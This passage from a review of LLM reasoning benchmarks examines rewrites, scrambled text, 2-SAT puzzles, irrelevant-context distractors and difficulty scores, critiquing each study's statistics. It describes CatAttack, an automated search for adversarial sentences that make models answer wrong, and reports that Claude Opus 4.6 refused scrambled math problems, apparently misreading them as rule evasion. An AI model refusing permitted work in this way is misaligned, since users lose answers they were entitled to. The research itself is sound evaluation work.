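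Awkward English is another possible cause. A language model translates each rewritten formula back into words under instructions not to simplify it. "A large complex is southeast of Baku" becomes a sentence about an x that "bears relation SoutheastOf to baku". The follow-up differs from the source in style as well as logical form, and the change is most damaging in the conclusion, which the model being tested has to understand to answer at all. Translating unchanged formulas the same way would show how much the style matters by itself.

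Zhou and colleagues checked for translations that changed the meaning by having GPT-5.4 screen a sample of 360 violations. It flagged 54, and human reviewers found four mistranslations among them. In one other case, the software misread a model's answer. Five errors in 360 give a false-report rate of about 1.4%, but the true rate may be higher because people reviewed only the translations that GPT-5.4 had flagged.

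The violation rate also misses errors where a model gives the same wrong answer to both versions. A model that answered "true" to everything would have no violations. The published figures for GPT-5.2 imply that it gave the same wrong answer twice in 16.4% of pairs. They also imply that it got both versions right in 56.8%, got the source right and the follow-up wrong in 16.5%, and got the source wrong but gave a different answer to the follow-up in 10.3%.

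### Disguised questions

*Don't Judge a Book by its Cover* (Borah, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) introduces Logifus, a procedure that rewrites questions in deliberately confusing ways meant to keep the answers the same. The paper's benchmark, LogiQAte, contains 1,108 questions of four types.

One family puzzle states that D is the wife of C and that C is the father of F, which makes D the mother of F. Logifus changes the second fact to "C is the grandfather's only son of F". If this means the paternal grandfather, his only son is F's father and the answer doesn't change. But it could also mean the maternal grandfather, whose only son would be F's uncle, making D F's aunt. The new wording is therefore ambiguous, so uncertainty in a model's answer is justified.

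Some of the logic questions have a similar flaw. In one example, Logifus replaces "Humans are mammals" with the claim that it is false that, if something is not an animal, then some human is not a mammal. Denying "if P then Q" means asserting P and denying Q, so the new sentence means that every human is a mammal and that something exists that is not an animal. The extra claim is harmless in most problems, but the two sentences are not equivalent, and checking the rewrite with a solver would have shown this. The researchers checked the simplified base questions with the theorem prover Prover9, but two annotators made the final check of the disguised ones.

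The disguises also add work, in a different way for each type of question. The scores below are for models that received no worked examples.

| Question type | Added work | GPT-5 | QwQ-32B (open) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal logic | undoing negations | 98% → 56% | 77% → 61% |
| Family relations, harder version | following up to five family links instead of one | 52% → 45% | 42% → 19% |
| Number series | decoding symbols into numbers | 77% → 60% | 55% → 53% |
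| Directions | tracking detours that cancel out | 64% → 44% | 59% → 37% |

A walk of 5 km north and 3 km east, for example, becomes a walk with six legs that ends in the same place. The number series have to be decoded. In one, the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 becomes Venus, Mars, Jupiter, Saturn. Anyone who counted the planets' positions from the Sun would get 2, 4, 5, 6, so the solver needs the right key. The hardest versions replace each number with its MD5 hash, a string of 32 seemingly random characters. GPT-5 decoded one such series and correctly worked out that the hidden term was 31, but it answered 141, the number that would follow the last term.

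GPT-5's drop on formal logic is the most striking result, but its size depends on the prompt. When the researchers asked for step-by-step reasoning, accuracy fell from 82% to 61%, half the drop seen without that request. The request had lowered the score on the original questions by 16 points, far more than chance would explain with 272 questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, running without extended reasoning, scored 69% on the disguised logic questions, well above GPT-5. Two human evaluators scored up to 99% on both the original and the disguised questions, so people can do the extra work. But the loose rewrites make it hard to tell how much of the models' drop is a failure of logic.

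### Scrambled text

Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, avoided faulty rewrites by using only changes that a script can reverse exactly. They applied 13 such changes to problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition. Three substitute or insert words, three mix in a second problem, three reverse the order of sentences, words or letters, and four arrange the text in a grid. Reversing the letters of each word, for instance, turns "A cook peels 6 shrimp a minute" into "A kooc sleep 6 pmirhs a etunim".

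The prompt explains how to undo the change and tells the model to restore the problem before solving it. Only one change, inserting "not not" before numbers and adjectives, needs no explanation. The researchers tested five open models, whose weights anyone can download, and three closed ones. Accuracy fell by an average of 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 47% for the open model Qwen3-30B and 53% for Nemotron-7B.

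Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, mostly because it refused to answer. The researchers suspect that its safety filters misclassified the scrambled text as an attempt to get around its rules. A refusal is still a failure for the user, but it is little evidence of whether the model could have solved the problem.

Golikov and colleagues argue that their changes keep the difficulty constant, because a person with pen and paper could decode the text easily. That is true of the mathematics but not of the whole task. A language model reads text in tokens, which are often whole words, and scrambling the letters breaks familiar words into unfamiliar pieces. The model has to reassemble them before it can begin. Its chance of success is roughly

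P(correct) = P(restores the text) × P(solves the restored problem).

The benchmark measures only the product of a model's restoration and solution rates, so a model that restores the text 70% of the time and solves 90% of the restored problems will score 63%, even if it is as good at mathematics as ever.

The results suggest that restoring the text is often the harder part. In two of the grid layouts, the text snakes through the grid, back and forth along the rows in one and up and down the columns in the other. The mathematics is identical, yet on the 2024 problems Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99% with rows and 65% with columns, while Qwen3-30B scored 16% with rows and about 1% with columns. When the text ran around the edge of a rectangle, Nemotron-7B wrote an average of 27,000 tokens per problem and solved none. The researchers counted any response that reached the 32,000-token limit as wrong.

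Decoding may also interfere with the mathematics that follows. In a separate experiment, the researchers gave models several ordinary problems in one prompt and scored only the last. All the open models did worse on that problem than when they were given it alone, although there was nothing to decode. If a long stretch of earlier work can lower accuracy, a model that has just used thousands of tokens to unscramble a question may solve it less well.

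### Separating wording from structure

Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems*, varied wording and logical structure separately. They used *2-SAT* puzzles, in which every rule, or clause, is an "or" between at most two simple statements. The solver must decide whether all the clauses can be true together. Computers can solve even huge 2-SAT puzzles quickly, so the inherent difficulty of the problem doesn't explain why a model fails.

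Suppose three people may come to a party, under these rules:

1. Ann comes or Ben comes.
2. Ann stays away or Ben comes.
3. Ben stays away or Cal comes.

Each rule amounts to two "if … then" statements. Rule 1 means that if Ben stays away, Ann comes, and if Ann stays away, Ben comes. An *implication graph* has a point for each statement and its opposite, and an arrow for each "if … then". Here, one arrow runs from "Ben stays away" to "Ann comes" (rule 1), and another from "Ann comes" to "Ben comes" (rule 2). If Ben stayed away, he would therefore have to come, which is a contradiction. So Ben must come, and by rule 3 Cal must come too. Ann can either come or stay away, so the puzzle has a solution.

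Adding a fourth rule, that at least one of Ben and Cal stays away, makes the puzzle impossible. If Ben comes, Cal must stay away, but by rule 3, if Cal stays away, so does Ben. The arrows now run from "Ben comes" to "Ben stays away" and back again. A 2-SAT puzzle is impossible exactly when some statement and its opposite lie on a loop like this.

The researchers generated puzzles with several kinds of structure and tested seven open models with 14 to 120 billion parameters. If a model answered that a puzzle had a solution, it also had to give one. The table shows results for the two strongest models on puzzles of about 50 clauses.

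| Structure | GPT-OSS-120B: right yes/no | GPT-OSS-120B: valid solution | Qwen3-Next-80B: right yes/no | Qwen3-Next-80B: valid solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A loop makes the puzzle impossible | 56.7% | – | 81.7% | – |
| Most statements must match or oppose another | 100% | 8.3% | 98.3% | 8.3% |
| Some statements have forced values | 100% | 98.3% | 100% | 76.7% |
| One clause links two separate groups | 100% | 83.3% | 100% | 61.7% |

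The puzzles in all four rows have about the same number of clauses, so length alone can't explain the differences. The yes/no scores are nearly useless for the last three rows, where every puzzle has a solution and a model can score 100% by always saying yes. Llama-3.3-70B nearly did that, and claimed a solution for 88.3% of the impossible puzzles.

Accuracy changed little when the researchers wrote the same clauses in six fixed formats, including party guests, lit rooms and locked doors. But it fell by about 25 points when a language model turned each clause into a short passage of a detective, spy or heist story. The stories usually preserved the logic, according to an automatic check that 95.4% of clauses passed on the first attempt. However, the model solving the puzzle had to find each "or" statement in a few sentences of narrative. Models could recover the clauses when that was their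 only task, so the difficulty seems to come from having to extract the logic and solve the puzzle together. *SATQuest* (2026) also found that open and closed models did worse on such puzzles when the format moved away from familiar mathematical notation.

Shuffling the clauses changes neither the logic nor the length, though related clauses may end up far apart. Shuffling changed accuracy on every type of puzzle and improved it on the one where most statements must match or oppose another. The researchers think that consecutive linked clauses had led models to commit too early to a wrong pattern. In another test, they added a copy of a 50-clause puzzle with the names changed. The copy needs no new reasoning because the same solution works, but the pair was about as hard for models as 100 different clauses, and they rarely detected the repetition.

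### Rewrites that help

Rewording can also make a problem easier. In *BREAK-THE-CHAIN*, Roh, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) rewrote 100 programming problems as stories or games, moved them to new settings, or changed their examples. They reported large drops for some models and large gains for others. Llama-3.1-8B gained the most, rising from 19% to 54.3% when the examples changed.

The real gains are probably much smaller. The paper gives scores by difficulty, and those for the original problems fit a set of 33 easy, 50 medium and 17 hard ones. By those counts, Llama-3.1-8B solved 31 of the 100 problems with changed examples, a gain of 12 points instead of the headline 35. The story versions raised Qwen2.5-Coder's score by 2 points instead of 20.7, and Gemini 2.0 Flash lost 3 points instead of gaining 7.4.

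Roh and colleagues suggest that some rewrites helped by spelling out what the original had left implicit. They cite 11 problems that Gemini 2.5 Flash solved only with supposedly distracting conditions added, although its 95% score on the originals allows at most five such problems. The tasks may also not have stayed the same. Llama-3.1-8B itself wrote the new versions, and another language model graded how well they preserved the logic, so some may have become easier and others impossible. Still, a gain of 12 points suggests that the original wording is not always the clearest, so a change in accuracy after a rewrite may partly reflect how well the original was written.

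### Open and closed models

Open models did much worse than closed ones on scrambled text, but not on rewritten logic. In LGMT, the open Llama 3.3 gave contradictory answers on 25.4% of pairs, slightly less often than the closed GPT-5.2 at 26.8%. On LogiQAte, the open QwQ-32B and the closed GPT-5 both lost about 27% of their accuracy on average. The gap on scrambled text may have little to do with openness. Golikov and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 at their highest reasoning settings, while the two open models that lost about half their accuracy have only 7 and 30 billion parameters.

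That kind of change now barely affects GPT-5.4, which has the highest average on the scrambled problems, but rewritten logic still causes errors in strong models. In LGMT, worked examples with step-by-step reasoning reduced violations, but only to 17.2% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 18.6% for GPT-5.2.

How much inconsistency remains depends partly on how hard the original problems are. In the test of contrapositives and negations, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 98.6% of the base questions correctly and got all five versions right in 96.9% of families. In LGMT, it solved only 69.4% of the source cases and gave contradictory answers on 22.1% of pairs. The model seems almost perfectly consistent on problems it can solve but unreliable on problems near the limit of its ability, where a small change in wording may be enough to change its answer.

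## Adding information that should not matter

A distractor test adds a fact that should not change a problem's answer, to see whether the model uses it anyway. Freda Shi and colleagues tried this in 2023 with GSM-IC, which adds irrelevant sentences to GSM8K questions. *Exploring LLM Reasoning Through Controlled Prompt Variations* (2025) recounts that a single added sentence substantially lowered accuracy, even on questions the models had solved without it. The best-known test of this kind is GSM-NoOp ("no operation"), which Mirzadeh and colleagues built in 2024 from their GSM-Symbolic templates. In one of its questions, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. He has 190 kiwis in total, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

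| Model | Variations | Variations with a distractor | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7% | 18.0% | 62.7 |
| Gemma2-27B-it | 88.3% | 30.0% | 58.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 91.7% | 54.1% | 37.6 |
| GPT-4o | 94.9% | 63.1% | 31.8 |
| o1-mini | 94.5% | 66.0% | 28.5 |
| o1-preview | 92.7% | 77.4% | 15.3 |

The paper's headline figure, a drop of up to 65%, seems to be the difference between Phi-3-mini's 18% and its 83.7% on the full GSM8K test. Even o1-preview, which had handled longer problems almost perfectly, lost 15 points. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that models turn statements into operations without understanding them. They noticed, for example, that models tended to multiply when a question mentioned a discount.

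### What a reasonable reader would do

People who mention five small kiwis while asking for a total usually have a reason. The philosopher Paul Grice argued in 1975 that listeners expect speakers to be relevant, and use that expectation to infer things the speakers don't say. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026) points out that the same expectation causes misunderstandings when speaker and listener start from different assumptions. School math problems strengthen the expectation because they rarely include a number the solver doesn't need, so a pupil might well decide that the small kiwis aren't supposed to count.

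The published examples are not equally fair. In one, Liam buys erasers, notebooks and paper at today's prices, and the question is what he should pay now, given that prices were 10% lower last year. The answer is $291, but o1-preview took off 10% and answered $261.90, which is a clear mistake. In another, the question is how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" three of the loaves and two of the muffins. The intended answer is $60, since giving bread away doesn't change its price, but both o1 models left out the donated items and answered $39. This answer is more excusable because the donation is a condition in the question itself.

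Examples should correct a model that has merely misunderstood what the tester wants. Mirzadeh and colleagues placed eight other GSM-NoOp questions before the target question, each with a solution that ignored its distractor. Llama3-8B scored the same as before, and Phi-3 scored slightly worse. This is good evidence that those two models had a real weakness, but both are small, and a stronger model might have learned from the examples.

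### Auditing the distractors

In March 2026, researchers reran the test and checked whether the distractors were actually irrelevant. Mirzadeh and colleagues had never released GSM-NoOp, so the researchers had to make their own version. They took ten variations of each of the 100 templates and had Claude Opus 4.6 write a distractor for every question, using three of the original examples as a guide. After they discarded malformed ones, 945 remained.

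Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then separately labeled each distractor as truly irrelevant, ambiguous or relevant. GPT-5.5 judged only 117 of them, or 12.4%, to be truly irrelevant. One that passed offers 15% off for buying at least 50 anchors, in a question about a smaller purchase. One that failed adds that a review changed three of Qasim's baskets from 3-pointers to 2-pointers. A solver who takes three points off Qasim's total is arguably right, but the answer key ignores the change.

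The researchers tested GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. On the full set of 945 questions, accuracy dropped about as much as it had in 2024. On the 117 audited questions, it dropped by at most two points, and none of the drops was statistically distinguishable from zero. Better models can't explain the smaller drop, at least for GPT-4o, because the researchers used the version that was current when the original paper came out. That model ignored irrelevant facts almost perfectly once the doubtful ones were removed, though it had seemed unable to do so in 2024.

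That is strong evidence against the original interpretation for GPT-4o, but the rerun has limits. With a sample of only 117 questions and an accuracy of 95%, the standard error is about two points, and it is larger if several questions come from the same template. The results rule out a drop of around 30 points but not one of three or four. The rerun also left out the small open models, which had lost the most in 2024. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the new distractors, so they may differ from the originals, although the similar drop on the unaudited set suggests that they were much alike.

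The two auditors also often disagreed. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.32. The formula is

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the share of cases on which two judges agree and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. GPT-5.5 kept 12% of the distractors and Claude Opus 4.6 kept 36%, so they would have agreed on about 61% by chance. If the kappa refers to the choice between keeping and rejecting a distractor, they actually agreed on about 73%. Some of the decisions do look arbitrary. GPT-5.5 accepted a remark that Luis had taken three unpaid days off in February, in a question about a later total, but the audit rejected a remark that some items had been on sale for €12 last month. Both concern the past, and a careful reader could set either aside.

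Strict filtering may therefore have removed the hardest fair questions along with the unfair ones. Claude Opus 4.6, the more lenient auditor, kept roughly 340 distractors, and accuracy showed no significant drop on those either, which is evidence against this. But both auditors are language models. If models share a tendency to treat certain irrelevant facts as relevant, the auditors will label those facts ambiguous and remove the questions that would have exposed the tendency.

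Testers could check whether an added detail is irrelevant by giving the altered question to people who have never seen the original. If nearly all of them give the old answer, the detail is irrelevant to a reasonable reader, and a model that uses it has made a mistake. If a third of them subtract the small kiwis, the question has two defensible answers and can't show much about reasoning. A distractor test needs some evidence of this kind that the correct answer hasn't changed, because a detail meant to be irrelevant may not be.

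### Distractors that cannot reach the answer

Another solution is to build problems in which the added facts cannot affect the answer. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) does this with a benchmark called GSM-DC. Each problem starts as a graph in which each point is a quantity and each arrow shows that one quantity depends on another. A program picks out the path of quantities that leads to the answer. It then adds distractors, which may depend on quantities in the path, but nothing in the path may depend on them. The program then turns the graph into sentences and shuffles them.

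In one problem, the Arts Campus has three T&T supermarkets, and the Science Park has one more Zion Market than that. The Arts Campus also has four times as many meat markets as the Science Park has Zion Markets. The solver must find the number of meat markets. The text also gives the number of supermarkets on the Engineering Campus and a number of seafood supermarkets that depends on the number of meat markets. The solver could work out both, but neither affects the answer.

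Accuracy still fell as distractors accumulated. On problems with five steps, xAI's Grok-3-Beta gave fully correct solutions 43% of the time with one distractor and 19% with fifteen. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 fell from 26% to 2%. A solution failed if it included a single unneeded quantity, even when the final answer was right. The accuracy of final answers also fell, but by less. The problems have an unusual rule that all arithmetic is modulo 5, meaning that only the remainder after division by 5 counts, so the 16 meat markets become 1. This may partly explain why GPT-4.1 did so badly with only one distractor. The experiment is stronger evidence that extra facts make these models include unneeded quantities than that they make them answer wrongly.

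### Cats and savings advice

A sentence about a different subject should be hard to mistake for part of the problem. Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, searched for such sentences automatically. In their method, CatAttack, GPT-4o adds text before or after a math problem, DeepSeek V3 tries to solve the altered problem, and a third model judges whether the answer is wrong. GPT-4o then revises the text, for up to 20 rounds.

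The search produced altered versions that DeepSeek V3 got wrong for 574 of the 1,618 problems it could otherwise solve. DeepSeek R1, a stronger reasoning model, also appeared to fail on 114 of these altered problems. When the researchers checked those 114 by hand, only 60% still meant the same as the original, even though the instructions to GPT-4o prohibited changing the meaning. R1's answer was wrong in about 80% of that group, so only about 55 of the 114 apparent failures were genuine.

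The researchers chose three sentences from the successes that could be added to any problem, and tried them on 225 new problems. The table shows how many times more often each model made errors with the sentence than without it. The second model is a smaller one trained on R1's outputs.

| Added sentence | DeepSeek R1 | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Advice to save at least 20% of one's earnings | 1.7× | 1.94× |
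| A remark that cats sleep for most of their lives | 1.0× | 1.24× |
| "Could the answer possibly be around 175?" | 2.0× | 1.24× |
| Any of the three | 3.0× | 2.83× |

Rajeev and colleagues write in their abstract that the cat sentence more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer, but by these figures it had no effect on R1 and little on the smaller model. The tripling in the last row is also less impressive than it looks. R1's error rate rose from 1.5% to 4.5%, but the combined figure counts a problem as failed if any of the three sentences led to a wrong answer. A model that ignored all three would still have three chances to slip, and if its slips were independent it would fail

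1 − 0.985³ = 4.4%

of the problems. The same calculation for the smaller model gives 8.2%, and the reported figure is 8.0%.

The savings advice and the suggested answer did seem to raise R1's error rate, though only by a few problems out of 225. But the suggestion is a hint from the user, and the advice can become relevant when a problem involves money, so neither is truly unrelated. In one example, Kim spends $25,000 to open a store, has expenses of $1,500 a month, and takes ten months to earn back the cost. The correct monthly revenue is $4,000. With the advice added, DeepSeek V3 answered $4,625, which is the revenue Kim would need if 20% of the monthly profit had to go into savings. The model probably treated the advice as a condition of the problem and calculated correctly.

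### Do reasoning models still lose accuracy?

Irrelevant text still makes reasoning models less accurate, but long or misleading additions do much more harm than a stray sentence. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) added a random document or someone else's chat history to questions from existing benchmarks. The scores below are for GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions.

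| Model | Question alone | With an unrelated document | With an unrelated chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.4% | 72.0% | 72.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 81.6% | 76.5% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 78.2% | 75.3% | 65.9% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 66.7% | 39.9% | 59.6% |

A random document cannot change the answer to a chemistry problem, so Gemini 2.5 Pro's 12-point drop is a real failure, even though it can be reasonable for a model to use a document that comes with a question. The drop is also too large to be due to chance. However, the models tested are from 2025, and stronger ones have since replaced them.

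The paper's headline drop of up to 80% is less informative. It comes from a small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, tested with distractors that another language model wrote to resemble each question. Lee and colleagues filtered out distractors that helped with the task, but some of those left may have changed it. They also averaged 11 tasks with a harmonic mean, which gives very low scores much more weight. Most of the drop comes from one customer-service task, where the model's score fell from 10.2% to 0.8%. With an ordinary average, the drop is 45%.

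More reasoning does not reliably help. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) found that most models became less accurate on simple counting questions with distractors as their reasoning grew longer. Some of the questions imitate the birthday paradox, a famous probability puzzle about people in a room, but ask only how many rooms there are. Models recognized the puzzle and sometimes overestimated the task's complexity. However, the link between length and error may arise partly because models tend to write more when they are already confused.

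*DAGGER* (2026) found that distractors in Bangla math problems hurt reasoning models less than standard ones, but still lowered the reasoning models' scores by 14 to 20 points, while those models used about five times as many tokens. The most damaging distractors gave quantities for people or things related to the ones in the question.

Plausible distractors also make models less accurate on harder material. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) added a red herring to 60 tasks from a graduate economics exam and tested 38 models. The share of responses with sound reasoning fell from 57.9% to 45.9%, and models that reason by default lost about as much accuracy as the others. The responses remained coherent, so a user who didn't know the answer would have had little reason to suspect a mistake.

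## Scoring how hard a variation is for a given model

The tests so far change a problem and check whether accuracy drops. None of them ranks variations of the same template by how likely a particular model is to fail each one. Mondorf and colleagues needed such a ranking for LPDS because searching for failures requires a way to tell which changes make a problem harder.

The method assumes that a model's response to a hard variation departs from the way it normally solves that problem. The *reference set* consists of 200 correct responses that the model gave to other variations of the same template. The model then answers the new variation, and the distance between its response and the reference set is the variation's *difficulty score*, or LPDS score. Item response theory, a standard method in educational testing, estimates a question's difficulty from the answers of many test-takers, while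 the LPDS score needs only one model. The score applies only to that model, so the 180-shrimp problem can be hard for one model and easy for another.

### Two distances

The simpler score compares the text of the responses. *Levenshtein distance*, or edit distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence into another. Mondorf and colleagues split each response into words, numbers and operators, and divide the number of edits by the length of the longer response. The result lies between 0, for identical responses, and 1. If Y is the new response and Y₁ to Y₂₀₀ are the references, the score is

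LD_min(Y) = min over k of [ edits(Y, Y_k) / max(|Y|, |Y_k|) ],

where |Y| is the length of Y.

Suppose the only reference is the line "180 / 12 = 15", from the 180-shrimp problem. On the 90-shrimp problem, a model writes "90 / 6 = 15". Two of the five items differ, so the distance is 0.4. If the model had mistakenly written "90 + 6 = 96", four items would differ and the distance would be 0.8. Even the correct line scores above 0, because its numbers differ from the reference's. With 200 references, one will often share some numbers with the new response, but a variation with rarely drawn numbers will still tend to score higher, even if the model solves it in the usual way.

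Taking the minimum distance allows for a model that solves a problem in several ways, since a response only has to resemble one reference. The researchers also tried the mean, median and maximum, but the minimum usually predicted failures best.

The other score compares what the network computes while it writes. At each layer, a model represents every token as a long list of numbers called a *hidden state*. In Meta's Llama-3.1-8B the list has 4,096 numbers. Mondorf and colleagues take the hidden states about two-thirds of the way through the network, at layer 21 of 32 for this model, and average them over all the tokens of the response. Each response becomes a single point H in a space of 4,096 dimensions. The references form a cloud of points with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, which records how widely the cloud spreads in each direction. The score is

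MD(H) = (H − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (H − μ).

This is the *Mahalanobis distance*, although textbooks usually take the square root. It measures how far a point is from the mean relative to the spread of the cloud in that direction. Take two dimensions, with the mean at (0, 0), variances of 4 and 1, and no correlation. The formula becomes

MD(x, y) = x²/4 + y²/1.

The points (4, 0) and (0, 4) are the same straight-line distance from the mean, but the first scores 16/4 = 4 and the second scores 16/1 = 16. The references vary widely along the first dimension and stay close together along the second, so the same departure from the mean is more unusual along the second and counts four times as much.

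### Templates from finance and engineering

Mondorf and colleagues tested the scores on 100 templates from GSM-Symbolic and 100 from each of two harder collections. For one of these, *FinChain* (2025), Xie, Orel and colleagues drafted 290 finance templates with the help of language models and had financial experts review them. The templates cover 58 topics in 12 areas, and the solutions average two steps at the basic level and about four at the advanced level. In one template, a company reports a tax expense of, say, $30,000, while the taxes it still owes rise from $8,000 to $10,000, so it has paid $28,000 in cash. Xie and colleagues accepted any answer within 5% of the true value, a tolerance borrowed from auditing. GPT-4.1 did best of the models they tested on the full set, with 84.7% of its answers correct. The problems follow US conventions, and *RusFinChain* (2026) adapts the approach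 to Russian.

The engineering templates come from *EngTrace* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025). The collection had 90 templates in chemical, electrical and mechanical engineering when Mondorf and colleagues used it, and has since grown to 150 with the addition of civil and industrial engineering. In one template, a mass on a spring starts with a given displacement and velocity, and the solver has to find its position after two seconds. The permitted values allow about 900 trillion variations.

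All of those variations have the same steps, but some are far more sensitive to small numerical errors. In two seconds, the heaviest mass on the softest spring completes about a seventh of an oscillation, while the lightest mass on the stiffest spring completes 95. In the second case, an error of 0.1% in the frequency puts the calculated motion off by about a tenth of an oscillation. Mondorf and colleagues told the models to round intermediate results and accepted final answers within about 1% of the true value. On the stiffest springs, a model that rounded as instructed could easily miss that tolerance.

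An error in a template affects every variation made from it. For the larger version of EngTrace, three experts reviewed each template and solved one variation by hand. In the first round, they rejected 15 of the 147 templates that three language models had approved. The earlier version may have contained similar mistakes, in which case some correct responses would have counted as failures.

Newer models solve nearly all of these problems on average, but they still fail on some variations, which a difficulty score could help find. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the best of 11 models that Gull and colleagues tested in full, reached a final-answer accuracy of 98.8%, but it solved all 15 variations of only 90% of the templates. The weakest model, gpt-oss-20b, solved all 15 for 31% of the templates.

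### How well the scores separate failures from successes

Mondorf and colleagues drew 1,000 variations of each template, which made 100,000 problems per collection. They tested seven open models from 2024, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, and checked whether the variations with high scores were the ones the models got wrong.

The main measure is the *AUC* (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen failed variation has a higher difficulty score than a randomly chosen solved one. Suppose a model fails two variations, which score 9 and 5, and solves three, which score 6, 4 and 3. Pairing each failed variation with each solved one gives six pairs. The failed variation has the higher score in five, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. An uninformative score would get an AUC of about 0.5.

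The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B. *Perplexity* measures how unlikely a text is under a model, and *self-certainty* measures how much the model's predictions concentrate on a few possible next tokens. Researchers often use both as signs of a model's confidence.

| Score | GSM-Symbolic | FinChain | EngTrace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance of the response | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
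| Edit distance of the response | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Self-certainty of the response | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Perplexity of the response | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Mahalanobis distance of the question | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Perplexity of the question | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.54 |

Across all models and collections, the Mahalanobis score's AUC ranged from 0.67 to 0.91. It beat edit distance in all 19 combinations tested, though usually by only a few hundredths.

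Perplexity is sometimes more useful than the table suggests. For Microsoft's Phi-4 on GSM-Symbolic, its AUC was 0.28, so the wrong response was the less surprising one in 72% of pairs, possibly because a model stuck repeating itself produces very predictable text. Reversing the score would give an AUC of 0.72. The Mahalanobis score's AUC for that model was much higher, at 0.91, and a tester doesn't have to work out whether to reverse it.

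The researchers computed the AUC within each template, so a score's ability to distinguish hard templates from easy ones does not raise its AUC. They averaged over templates, weighting each by its number of failed–solved pairs. A template the model solves half the time has 500 × 500 = 250,000 pairs, while one with ten failures has 10 × 990 = 9,900. The average therefore mostly reflects templates on which the model often fails. It is much weaker evidence that the score can find rare failures, which are the ones random sampling misses.

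The odds ratio measures how much the odds of a correct answer change as the score rises. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM-Symbolic, it is 0.14 for each standard deviation of the Mahalanobis score. If the model solves 90% of variations with an average score, its odds there are 9 to 1. At one standard deviation above average, the odds fall to 9 × 0.14 = 1.26 to 1, which is an accuracy of about 56%. At two standard deviations above average, accuracy is about 15%.

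The odds ratio on EngTrace is 0.02, which looks much stronger, but the AUC is slightly lower. A few extreme scores can inflate the standard deviation, making one standard deviation much larger than the usual difference between two variations. The same effect may explain why the question's own Mahalanobis score has an odds ratio of 0.25 on EngTrace but an AUC of only 0.57. The confidence intervals also look too narrow. The interval for the odds ratio of 0.14 runs from 0.13 to 0.14, but the regression assumes that the score has the same effect in every template. The regression also excludes templates on which the model failed fewer than ten of the 1,000 variations.

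### How the errors change

Mondorf and colleagues also read responses with low, medium and high scores. They found mostly correct solutions at the low end, small arithmetic errors in the middle, and often severe failures at the top. Their clearest example is the template about a child who copies out a writing system several times, copies part of it once more, and then copies everything again. These are three responses from Qwen-2.5-7B:

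| Score | Variation | Response | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 28 letters, eight times, then 2/8 of them | (224 + 7) × 2 = 462 | 462 |
| Medium | 24 letters, nine times, then two-fourths of them | 216 + 12 + 228 = 356 | 456 |
| High | "the alphabet", nine times, then half of it | (26 + 13) × 26 = 1,014 | 494 |

In the medium case, the model set up the problem correctly but made a mistake in the last addition. In the high-scoring case, it wrote that the child copied the alphabet 26 times, replacing the nine repetitions with the number of letters. It then multiplied by 26 again for no good reason.

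The model had learned that the alphabet has 26 letters, but having to supply the number itself may have caused the error. The published examples come from only three templates and one model. They illustrate the claim that higher scores mean worse errors, but the researchers did not test this by grading the severity of errors across the full set.

### Detecting a failure is easier than predicting one

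The response-based scores have an obvious advantage because a tester can compute them only after the model has answered. A wrong answer usually contains wrong numbers and wrong steps, and every reference is a correct response, so some of the distance from the references reflects the mistake itself. To that extent, the score detects a failure that has already happened.

The results for questions alone support this. When Mondorf and colleagues computed the Mahalanobis score from the wording of the question, before the model had written anything, its AUC fell to between 0.52 and 0.58 across the models and collections, only slightly better than chance. LPDS still uses this score, which takes little compute, to shortlist candidates during its beam search. The questions may contain more information than such scores extract, since none of them directly measures the size of the numbers, and digit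 load predicted errors for some models in the re-analysis of GSM-Symbolic.

A difficulty score is more useful for ranking the variations a model got right than for finding its wrong responses, because the template already comes with the correct answer to each variation. If a correct response with a high score is a near miss, similar variations are good places to look for failures. To check for near misses, a tester could sample several new responses to each variation the model solved and see whether it fails more often on those with high scores. Mondorf and colleagues collected one greedy response per variation, so their validation doesn't separate near misses from solutions that merely look unusual.

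### Correct but unusual solutions

The shrimp problem can also be solved by adding the times per shrimp. Peeling takes 1/6 of a minute per shrimp and sautéing takes 10/30, so each shrimp takes half a minute and 90 take 45 minutes. If a model nearly always works out the two total times separately, a response that adds the times per shrimp will be far from its references, and the variation will count as hard even though the model solved it.

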